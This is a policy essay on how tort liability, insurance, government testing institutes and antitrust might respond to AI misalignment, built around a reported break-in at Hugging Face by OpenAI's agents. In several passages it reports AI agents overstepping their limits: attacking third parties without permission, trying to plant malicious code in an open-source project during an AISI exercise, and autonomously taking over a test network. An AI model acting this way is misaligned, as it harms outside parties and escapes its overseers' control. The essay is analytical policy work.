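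California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. He calls OpenAI's practices a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or other shared rights. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. A California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against manufacturers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against an opioid maker in 2021.

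OpenAI's spokesperson answered the suit in terms of alignment, describing a transparent effort "to understand and address misaligned model activity" and objecting that the suit singled out the company for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. This is a clear example of what critics of the misalignment framing describe, because the company presented a problem in its models as a shared research challenge and offered its own reports, safeguards and monitoring framework as the remedy. The attorney general, Bonta, was not persuaded. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." He uses the same facts about deceptive, disobedient models as evidence that OpenAI knew it was testing something dangerous.

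The point about other labs may not help OpenAI in court either. Courts consider industry practice but don't have to accept it as good enough. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though few tugs carried them. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

LASST is suing for an order that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's systems, directly or through its agents. It isn't asking for damages. Florida went further in September, when its attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as part of a suit filed in June. The state also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable in that suit, which could worry an executive who expects the company to pay any fine.

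### Charging for a disaster before it happens

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil points out that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. If a disaster kills everyone or bankrupts the developer, no court can make the developer pay, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent such disasters. Weil particularly blames American law for requiring plaintiffs to prove negligence and for rarely allowing punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

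Weil would make developers strictly liable and let courts award punitive damages in near-miss cases, where a smaller harm shows that the company had been risking a much larger one. Suppose that a company's conduct carries a probability *p* of an uncompensable loss *L*, and a probability *q* of a smaller harm that reaches court. The extra damages in each such case should then be

*p* × *L* / *q*

If an AI company creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, the expected loss is $100 million. If there is also a 1% chance of a smaller harm that reaches court, the court should add $10 billion to the damages in that case. The company's expected payment from that addition is also $100 million, so it has a financial reason to spend up to that amount on removing the risk, using whatever method it chooses.

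The result is very sensitive to the probabilities, which someone has to estimate:

| Chance of the $10 trillion loss | Expected loss | Extra damages if a smaller case has a 1% chance | Extra damages if it has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

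Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than the factor of 100 between the top and bottom rows, and a jury would have to choose among them. Awards would also be hard to collect when near misses are rare, because each award would have to cover a larger share of the charge. As the right-hand column shows, the award soon exceeds what any company could pay.

The US Constitution may also prevent very large punitive awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and in 2007 that juries may not use them to punish harm to people outside the case. If Hugging Face had suffered $50 million of damage, an award of $10 billion would be 200 times that. An older precedent supports Weil's position. In 1993 the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 injury, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done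 much more harm if it had succeeded.

Weil concedes another objection, that liability could give companies "strong incentives to eliminate warning shots" without much reducing the risk of catastrophe. A developer might train its agents not to commit the minor break-ins that lead to lawsuits, without fixing whatever would make a stronger agent dangerous. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. An agent's escape from a test network seems to qualify, since better containment would reduce both risks, but a chatbot's bad medical advice probably doesn't.

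### When the company can't pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets faces a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million. A $300 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth the cost to the public, but the developer's shareholders would lose money on it.

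Near-miss damages reduce this problem, because a court can collect them while the company still exists. They don't help when a start-up worth $5 billion owes $10 billion, so Weil's framework also includes compulsory insurance, with requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Insurance would turn a remote threat into an annual bill. If the developer had to insure the full trillion dollars, its premium would be at least $1 billion, and the $300 million precaution would pay for itself. The insurer would also have its own money at stake, so it would want to inspect the company, set conditions and charge less for safer conduct. It could do this before anyone was hurt, which a court usually can't.

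But nobody could sell that policy. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, have roughly $750 billion in capital, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too. If the law required only $500 million of cover, the insurer's expected payout from the same disaster would be 0.1% of that, or $500,000, so it would have little reason to spend more than that to prevent a risk with an expected cost to the public of $1 billion.

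AI also lacks some of what makes ordinary insurance work. Car accidents are mostly independent of one another, so one year's premiums cover that year's crashes. But thousands of businesses may run the same AI model, so a single fault could produce claims from all of them in the same week. Insurers have decades of records on car crashes but hardly any on autonomous agents, and each new model makes the old records less useful.

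### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the most private insurance available, which was then $60 million. The federal government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act capped liability at the total.

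In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with a commitment by the operators to share the cost of an accident. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Above that, liability ends and Congress decides what to do. In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their usual legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

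Because every operator would pay for one operator's accident, each has a reason to watch the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up a body to inspect plants and compare their performance. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for that accident, well within the liability cap. A worse accident would exceed the cap many times over. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. The cap therefore leaves most of the risk of a very bad accident with the public.

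In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Developers of frontier models would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused or easily could have caused a catastrophe. Nobody else would be liable for those events, so victims would know whom to sue. Trout expects insurers to model risks, monitor their clients and lobby for stricter regulation, as he thinks they did for nuclear power. He doesn't regard insurance as a substitute for regulation.

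A shared pool would be harder to build for AI. The nuclear pool spreads its cost over more than ninety reactors. To raise the same $16 billion, each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would have to promise about $2.6 billion. They could afford it, but the total would be small beside the losses in Weil's example. The companies are also fierce competitors and might be reluctant to let one another inspect their models.

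In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout separately proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for risks that no private insurer can bear. It would charge each developer a compulsory fee equal to the expected harm, or about $1 billion in the example above. Officials would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers' own. To encourage honesty, they would reward answers that turned out more common than the group had predicted. Honest estimates could still be wrong, and if they ranged from 0.01% to 1%, the fee could be anything from $100 million to $10 billion.

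Political pressure could also push the price down. The American government's flood insurance programme charged many homeowners too little for decades and ended up owing the Treasury more than $20 billion. An AI company threatened with a $10 billion fee would lobby at least as hard as those homeowners did. Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, with public money going to the projects that developers chose to support. So even this outside constraint would fund technical work, partly under the companies' direction.

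### What insurers will cover

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Since January 2026, standard wording from the data company Verisk has let American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policy. The *Financial Times* reported in late 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

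Exclusions could improve safety, because a business that knows its usual policy won't cover an AI agent may use fewer agents or demand better ones. But if nothing replaces that cover, people harmed by a small company may find it has neither insurance nor the money to compensate them.

Some insurers sell separate AI policies. Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by chatbot mistakes. Another new firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has AI agents tested against a standard it helped write and links its insurance to the results. This testing is close to the outside checking that advocates of insurance hope for, but the policies mainly cover businesses that use AI, for commercial losses from problems such as wrong answers and leaked data.

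Frontier developers are much harder to insure. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one source said the true figure was far lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3% of the $10 billion award in Weil's example.

### How much should courts decide?

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND study by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concludes that developers already face substantial liability under existing law, particularly if they neglect the industry's best safety practices. It also finds great uncertainty about that liability, because tort law varies by state and courts have seldom dealt with comparable cases. The study suggests that developers and advocates publish better safety practices, since these can influence what courts regard as reasonable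 care. Alignment research would then have a legal use outside the companies that did it, because once one lab shows that a method works, a plaintiff can ask why another lab didn't use it.

Ramakrishnan also wrote an article with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, which argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that companies create risks for other people when they train and release frontier models. A regulator has to know which precautions work before it can require them. Under strict liability, the company can work that out itself and has to pay if it gets it wrong.

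This is an advantage when there is no agreed test for alignment. Liability is weaker for harm that can't be undone, because it makes the company pay afterwards, while a regulator with the power to block a release could act before the harm. Many supporters of liability want both liability and a regulator with that power.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House in 2025, also distrusts courts, but because they leave judges and juries to decide, case by case and after the fact, what AI developers should have done. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Certification might give companies clearer rules than a series of jury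 verdicts would. But the trade gives up a check that works even when the government is inattentive, and it relies on private certifiers whose clients can shop around. As Ball describes it, the protection is for misuse, so a company could still face a claim if its agent attacked someone without being instructed to.

### The law in December 2026

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. These laws largely leave compensation to ordinary tort law. SB 1047 would have gone a little further by letting the attorney general seek damages for a breach of its duties.

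State legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers liable, however careful they had been, when a model injured someone other than its user through conduct that would be wrongful in a human. California's SB 813, which used an idea like Ball's, would have given certified developers a defence in court. Neither bill passed that year. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield a frontier developer from liability for mass deaths or at least $1 billion of damage if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. An ordinary negligence claim would fail under that rule. OpenAI's support for the bill is strong evidence for the weak claim, since the company talks about misalignment in public while backing a law that would protect it from paying for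 the worst results.

The European Union's revised product liability directive will soon make some claims easier. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. But only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover systems that a developer has kept for internal use, so it wouldn't help a European company in Hugging Face's position. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, which would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims, including those brought by businesses. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

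U.S. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act in October that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The month before, Senate negotiators had been discussing a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan. A duty in federal law could remove one hurdle in a negligence case if injured people, and not only the government, could rely on it.

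The SAFE AI Act draft addresses misalignment most directly, because its liability clause covers models' unintended actions against third parties. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office had emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers when it announced the outline in November, and did not mention liability. Under the draft's clause, an agent's departure from its developer's intentions would be part of the plaintiff's case. If OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach as misaligned activity, it would be helping to prove the claim against it.

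The clause would also raise new disputes about intention. A company that told its agent to find security flaws by any means might argue that it intended the resulting break-in, and the plaintiff would then have to rely on other law. Because the clause covers only third parties, customers would still depend on their contracts and on ordinary product liability. The clause also wouldn't solve the judgment-proof problem unless Congress added an insurance requirement.

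The warning in Anthropic's prospectus about misalignment and unpredictable legal claims gives shareholders a reason to press the company to be more careful or to lobby for a liability shield like the one in Illinois.

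## Can government institutes supply technical skill that does not depend on the labs?

A judge deciding whether a developer was careless, or an insurer setting the developer's premium, needs someone who can test the model and doesn't work for the company that built it. Several governments now employ people to test advanced models at AI safety institutes. These institutes show that technical work on misalignment can happen outside the labs, but most get access to a new model before release only if its developer agrees.

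### Three public testers

The British government announced its institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of advanced AI. It is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reports £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion, and it tests leading models before release under agreements with their developers. It has no statutory power to demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release.

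The government once planned an AI bill that would have made the institute an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers don't run from day to day, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Parliament has not passed such a bill. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the House of Lords much the same answer that October, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

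Regulating uses of AI instead of models, as opponents of California's SB 1047 also advocated, can miss harm that a model causes before it is deployed. A bank or hospital regulator encounters a model only after a bank or hospital starts using it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing at OpenAI.

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute within the standards agency NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for that fiscal year, a small fraction of AISI's present budget. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. CAISI negotiates voluntary agreements and assesses foreign models. It must also oppose foreign rules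 that burden American companies, so the same office examines American developers and defends their interests abroad. It can't block a model, though the draft SAFE AI Act would give it binding powers.

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand documents and examine a model through a technical interface or its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the examination. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A European developer still doesn't need approval before releasing a model.

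| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | 2023 | 2023–24 | 2024 |
| Renamed | February 2025 | June 2025 | No |
| Resources | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 | About 125 staff in 2025 |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By legal demand |
| Power over a model on sale | None | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

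The AI Office has the strongest powers of the three, including a legal right to inspect source code, but it has less technical skill of its own. Inspections are of little use without people who know what to look for, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models.

### A test before release, from access to result

In AISI's latest large test under the voluntary system, OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of its model GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI also let AISI test with safety filters off, which ordinary customers can't do. Testers need this because the filters can hide what a model can do, and someone who steals the model or a determined attacker might get round them.

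AISI tests both capability and alignment, and a model that looks dangerous in capability tests can still look well behaved in alignment tests. The November test measured capability. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design. AISI's earlier simulations each contained a weakness for the model to find, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one had no deliberately planted route in. The models had to take control of the network's most sensitive part without human help.

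| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, that would happen less than 5% of the time, so luck doesn't explain the result.

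The conditions favoured the attacker, however. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's caveats. No human or AI defenders responded to the attack, one set of standard Windows protections was off, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most companies now rely on. The test therefore shows that the models can defeat a carefully designed network when no one responds to the attack, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would get into a real company.

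At the median price, the twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in total, a trivial expense for a government. The five months of skilled work on the network and OpenAI's permission to test the model were harder to obtain.

### What happens after a bad result

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the last test and gave it the company's highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical". AISI published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, and judged that they supported OpenAI's rating.

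The rating comes from OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI applies it to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. AISI helped check whether the model met this threshold, but OpenAI had set the threshold and also decided that its safeguards were good enough for a model that met it. AISI therefore had a share in only one of the three powers that separate an external constraint from an in-house fix.

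Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations, as possible victims, to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of defence outside the model, and here a test of the model prompted it. But it puts the cost on every organisation with a network to protect, when the company that built the model might have been able to reduce the danger more cheaply.

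AISI's alignment tests have sometimes given outsiders information they would not have had from the developer. OpenAI's safety overview described GPT-6 Astra as "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked other organisations' software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve overall on a company's tests and still get worse in one kind of situation. But a customer who read only OpenAI's overview would have had no reason to suspect an increase in unauthorised attacks.

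That comparison is the best evidence that public alignment research adds something. An institute with no product to sell looked for a different failure and published what it found. The institute still had no say in whether OpenAI kept selling the model.

### When AISI's own test went wrong

A government laboratory can also lose control of an agent. On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after Hugging Face announced that OpenAI's agents had attacked it, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI has found no resulting harm. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious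 code into an open-source project, but a maintainer spotted the code and refused to approve it.

The agents were misaligned in the ordinary sense, but AISI also found several causes in its own setup. It had given the agents open access to the internet and had no system designed to monitor the exercise in real time. The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat exceeding its limits as the only way to finish the task. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

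System-safety researchers such as Dobbe would expect an account like this, in which the model's behaviour is one cause among several. It is also evidence that a laboratory can be careless without commercial pressure, since AISI had nothing to sell.

AISI paused its riskiest tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls and could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre helped, and AISI planned an independent review by METR. Still, AISI largely decided for itself what had gone wrong, what would count as fixing it, and when to start again. It was much more open about the failure than a company facing lawsuits is likely to be, but a public tester still needs an outside check, especially if a law gives it power over others.

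### Ties to the companies

Government institutes depend most obviously on the labs for access. AISI recently signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, but such memorandums normally aren't binding. An institute that publishes an embarrassing finding risks a slower reply the next time it asks for access. AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that it doesn't simply withhold such findings, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra to test about six weeks later. Outsiders can't tell whether AISI has softened other findings or avoided a question.

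Open-weight models reduce an institute's dependence on the labs, because it can download them without permission. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If every closed developer shut an institute out, it could still study comparable abilities, but it would learn about a new danger months after customers had started using the closed models that posed it.

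AISI's technical leaders also come from a small pool. Jade Leung, who led the governance team at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. In June 2026 AISI still listed Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as its research director, and between them they had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. An institute could hardly test frontier models without such people, because few others have worked on one. Irving went from AISI to Resolution, the charity-funded alignment organisation, so AI companies aren't the only employers that can draw staff away from government.

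Former lab employees may know where to look for problems that a company would prefer to leave alone, but they may also share the company's assumptions about which problems matter. A rule against testing a former employer's models for a year or two would address personal loyalty but not those assumptions. An institute would need to hire some people from other fields, such as accident investigation or medicine, to address them.

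The government has its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers, and it is not a disinterested judge of a model it hopes to buy. In February 2025, DSIT, then AISI's parent department, announced the institute's new name in a press release that included a statement from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He promised to keep working closely with the institute and looked forward to exploring how Anthropic's model Claude could help government agencies.

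The government abolished that department in 2026 and moved AI policy and dealings with AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). It also created an AI Taskforce to find opportunities for growth. Leung is now both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The arrangement lets AISI raise safety concerns where ministers plan for growth, but it also brings the institute closer to people whose plans a bad test result could upset.

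### The Alignment Project

Besides testing models, AISI pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI systems under human control, through a fund called the Alignment Project. The fund began in July 2025 with £15 million. Its backers include charities and the Canadian government's AI safety institute, but also Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division. In February 2026, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund's new total of about £27 million.

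The Alignment Project shows that universities and independent groups can do alignment research with public money and publish what they learn. This contradicts one premise of the critique, that alignment research has to happen in the labs.

It fits another part of the critique well. The government responded to fear of misalignment by paying for technical research, but refused its own institute the power to act on the results. The companies are free to use or decline whatever the researchers discover. A donor can benefit from this arrangement without interfering with any grant.

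### Complaints about the institute's remit

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, argued in 2024 that laboratory tests of a model can't establish that the products built on it are safe. It wanted the law to give AISI and other regulators access to models, training data and documentation, and to let them block releases that looked too dangerous. The government effectively rejected these proposals in its answers in Parliament.

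The change of name drew a second round of criticism. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the removal of bias from its remit. AI Now, an American research group often critical of the technology industry, objected to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the partnership as a turn toward military and national-security uses of frontier AI, and warned that an enemy could exploit weaknesses in the models.

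Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, defended the name in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, writing that it better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications (Kyle, 2025). His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are misuse. AISI nevertheless continued to research alignment, control and autonomy, and its July incident showed why that research was needed.

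The renaming is a small natural experiment on framing. Ministers moved from the language of safety, which is associated with runaway machines, to the language of crime and national security. The institute had no power over developers either before or after the change. The British government seems to have withheld that power for reasons that had little to do with how it described the danger.

AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute also raise a valid concern that more money for testing would not resolve. Staff at a public institute work outside the labs, but they still mostly study models. If a chatbot harms patients because a hospital has too few nurses to check its advice, a better test of the chatbot may miss the cause. AISI does some research on society's resilience, but a regulator with inspectors in hospitals is better placed to find such problems.

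### Voluntary, licensed or compulsory testing

An independent tester has to be able to see the model, understand it, and publish a bad result without the developer's permission. Each of the three main designs secures these abilities in a different way.

| Design | Staff | Money | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary public testing | Specialists who can design new tests, with limits on testing a former employer | A public budget fixed for several years | A right to publish without the developer's consent |
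| Private evaluators under public licence | A smaller public team able to repeat the evaluators' work | A levy on developers, which the regulator pays out | Guaranteed access, and licences that the regulator can revoke |
| Public testing with power to block | Testers, lawyers and a separate group that makes the decision | Taxes, or a levy fixed by law | Power to demand models, including internal ones; deadlines; appeals |

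There is a serious argument for voluntary testing. AISI says that working closely with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop models, and engineers may speak more freely to a research partner than to an official who can fine their employer. Voluntary testing is also quick to set up. But it works least well on the companies that most need it, because a careless developer can decline. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

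Private evaluators already do some of this work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model on 226 hacking problems. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also found a jump between the two models in its own test, which makes both results more believable. But Irregular's business depends on developers' cooperation, and a licence alone wouldn't remove that dependence. The regulator would also have to choose the evaluator for each model and pay it from a common fund.

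A government that licensed private evaluators would also need staff who could tell a thorough evaluation from a poor one. If they repeated one test in ten without warning, an evaluator that often cut corners would have good reason to expect to be caught. Licensing therefore reduces the number of technical staff a government needs, but the government still needs some.

Compulsory testing would take fairly few people. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and each model takes ten testers six weeks. That is 1,200 weeks of work, or about 27 people working 45 weeks a year. AISI already has over 100 technical staff, though it would need many of them to build new tests as models become too capable for the old ones, and to study models that companies use only internally. Money is a small obstacle too. If six companies split AISI's whole budget, each would pay £11 million.

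The law would be harder to write because it would have to specify when a company must hand over a model, how long the tester may keep it and who can overrule the decision. It could split the powers between agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence about an American plane crash but can't ground a plane, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's job. Investigators who don't make the rules have less reason to play down a failure of the rules. Under a similar arrangement, AISI or CAISI would have a legal right to test any frontier model and publish the results, and a separate regulator would decide whether to stop the model.

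That regulator would often have to decide without proof. AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November 2026 and published by the government, described the limits of present knowledge. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems. A law that made developers prove a model was safe might force an honest regulator to refuse every model at the frontier, while a law that made the regulator prove danger would let through a misaligned model that behaved well during tests. Legislators would have to choose between those errors, however much technical skill an institute had.

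## Do the outside remedies leave market structure alone?

A regulator that blocks a model changes what its developer may do, but not who owns the developer. Most of the outside remedies favored by people worried about misalignment also leave ownership unchanged. Critics can therefore make the narrower complaint that safety campaigners want to constrain the labs but take for granted that a few private companies will own the models, chips and cloud services.

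### Who would own AI under the safety groups' plans

The outside remedies do largely leave market structure alone. None of the Future of Life Institute's seven recommendations in 2023 dealt with mergers or ownership, nor did any of the three demands in the September 2026 letter to the Senate. MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to move their large clusters to monitored sites, but not to give up the chips.

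Not all the outside remedies leave market structure alone. SB 1047 and SB 53 included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. SB 1047 also had a uniform-price rule, a traditional way of controlling monopolies, until Wiener dropped it. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from ControlAI, proposes an international laboratory for advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute has offered grants for research into how to stop AI from concentrating power.

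Someone who expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone has little reason to care which company owns it. Coalitions also tend to avoid subjects that would divide their members. The September letter's signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, and they might not agree on whether to break up Google.

### Problems of technology and problems of capitalism

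The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in August 2026 that people confuse AI's technological problems with its market problems. A model that mixes up facts has a technological problem, but who benefits from AI and who pays for its electricity depend on market incentives. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, he imagines an AI assistant for a doctor. The doctor could spend more time with each patient, or managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The assistant could be equally well aligned in both cases.

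Schneier objects to pauses and federal screening of frontier models because they treat AI's dangers as technological and overlook the social problems behind them. He prefers strict antitrust enforcement, taxes on profits and charging companies for the energy and environmental costs of AI. His criticism applies to some external constraints as well as to in-house fixes.

His distinction works less well for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Commercial pressure may have contributed to that breach, but agents also acted without permission during tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell. Technical work on misalignment would still be needed under a different owner.

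Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* and list safety and regulation among five "decoys". They compare a decoy to a magician's misdirection. Critics argue about technical or legal details while companies and their investors build up wealth, infrastructure and political influence. Nobody has to plan this, because well-meaning critics create some of the decoys themselves.

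The idea fits SB 1047, whose sponsors fought the labs for months without threatening anyone's ownership. But it is hard to test, because if demands for safety and regulation can both be decoys, nearly any campaign that leaves the industry intact will seem to confirm it.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) use the word alignment to argue for changing the economy. They think AI is unlikely to serve human wellbeing if companies develop it in a system whose goal is endless growth. They also fear that a superintelligence might learn to pursue growth at humanity's expense, though they offer no experiment showing that models pick up the goals of the surrounding economy. Their simpler point, that competition for profit works against safety, doesn't depend on models doing so. Fear of misalignment leads them to demand new owners for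 the labs, a more radical remedy than most critics of the term have proposed.

### Separating clouds from models

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Many companies sell applications, but a few dominate the chip layer, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud. These three also develop their own models and have invested billions in OpenAI or Anthropic.

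Governments can already use merger control to block a takeover that would substantially reduce competition, or to make the companies sell part of the business first. Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* recommends that authorities examine partnerships in the same way, since large technology companies have often bought stakes in AI labs without taking them over. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Merger control also doesn't address companies that became dominant through their own growth.

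**Structural separation** forbids a company to operate in two layers of an industry at once. In 1906 Congress barred American railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they couldn't favour those goods over a rival's. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), an AI Now Institute report that is more about the industry's power than its models' behaviour, suggests two versions for AI. Governments could keep cloud companies out of the market for general-purpose models, or make the largest technology companies sell their cloud businesses. Either rule would stop Google from both running a major cloud service and developing Gemini. Narechania and Sitaraman like separation partly because it is easy to enforce, since officials need to know only whether a company is in the forbidden business.

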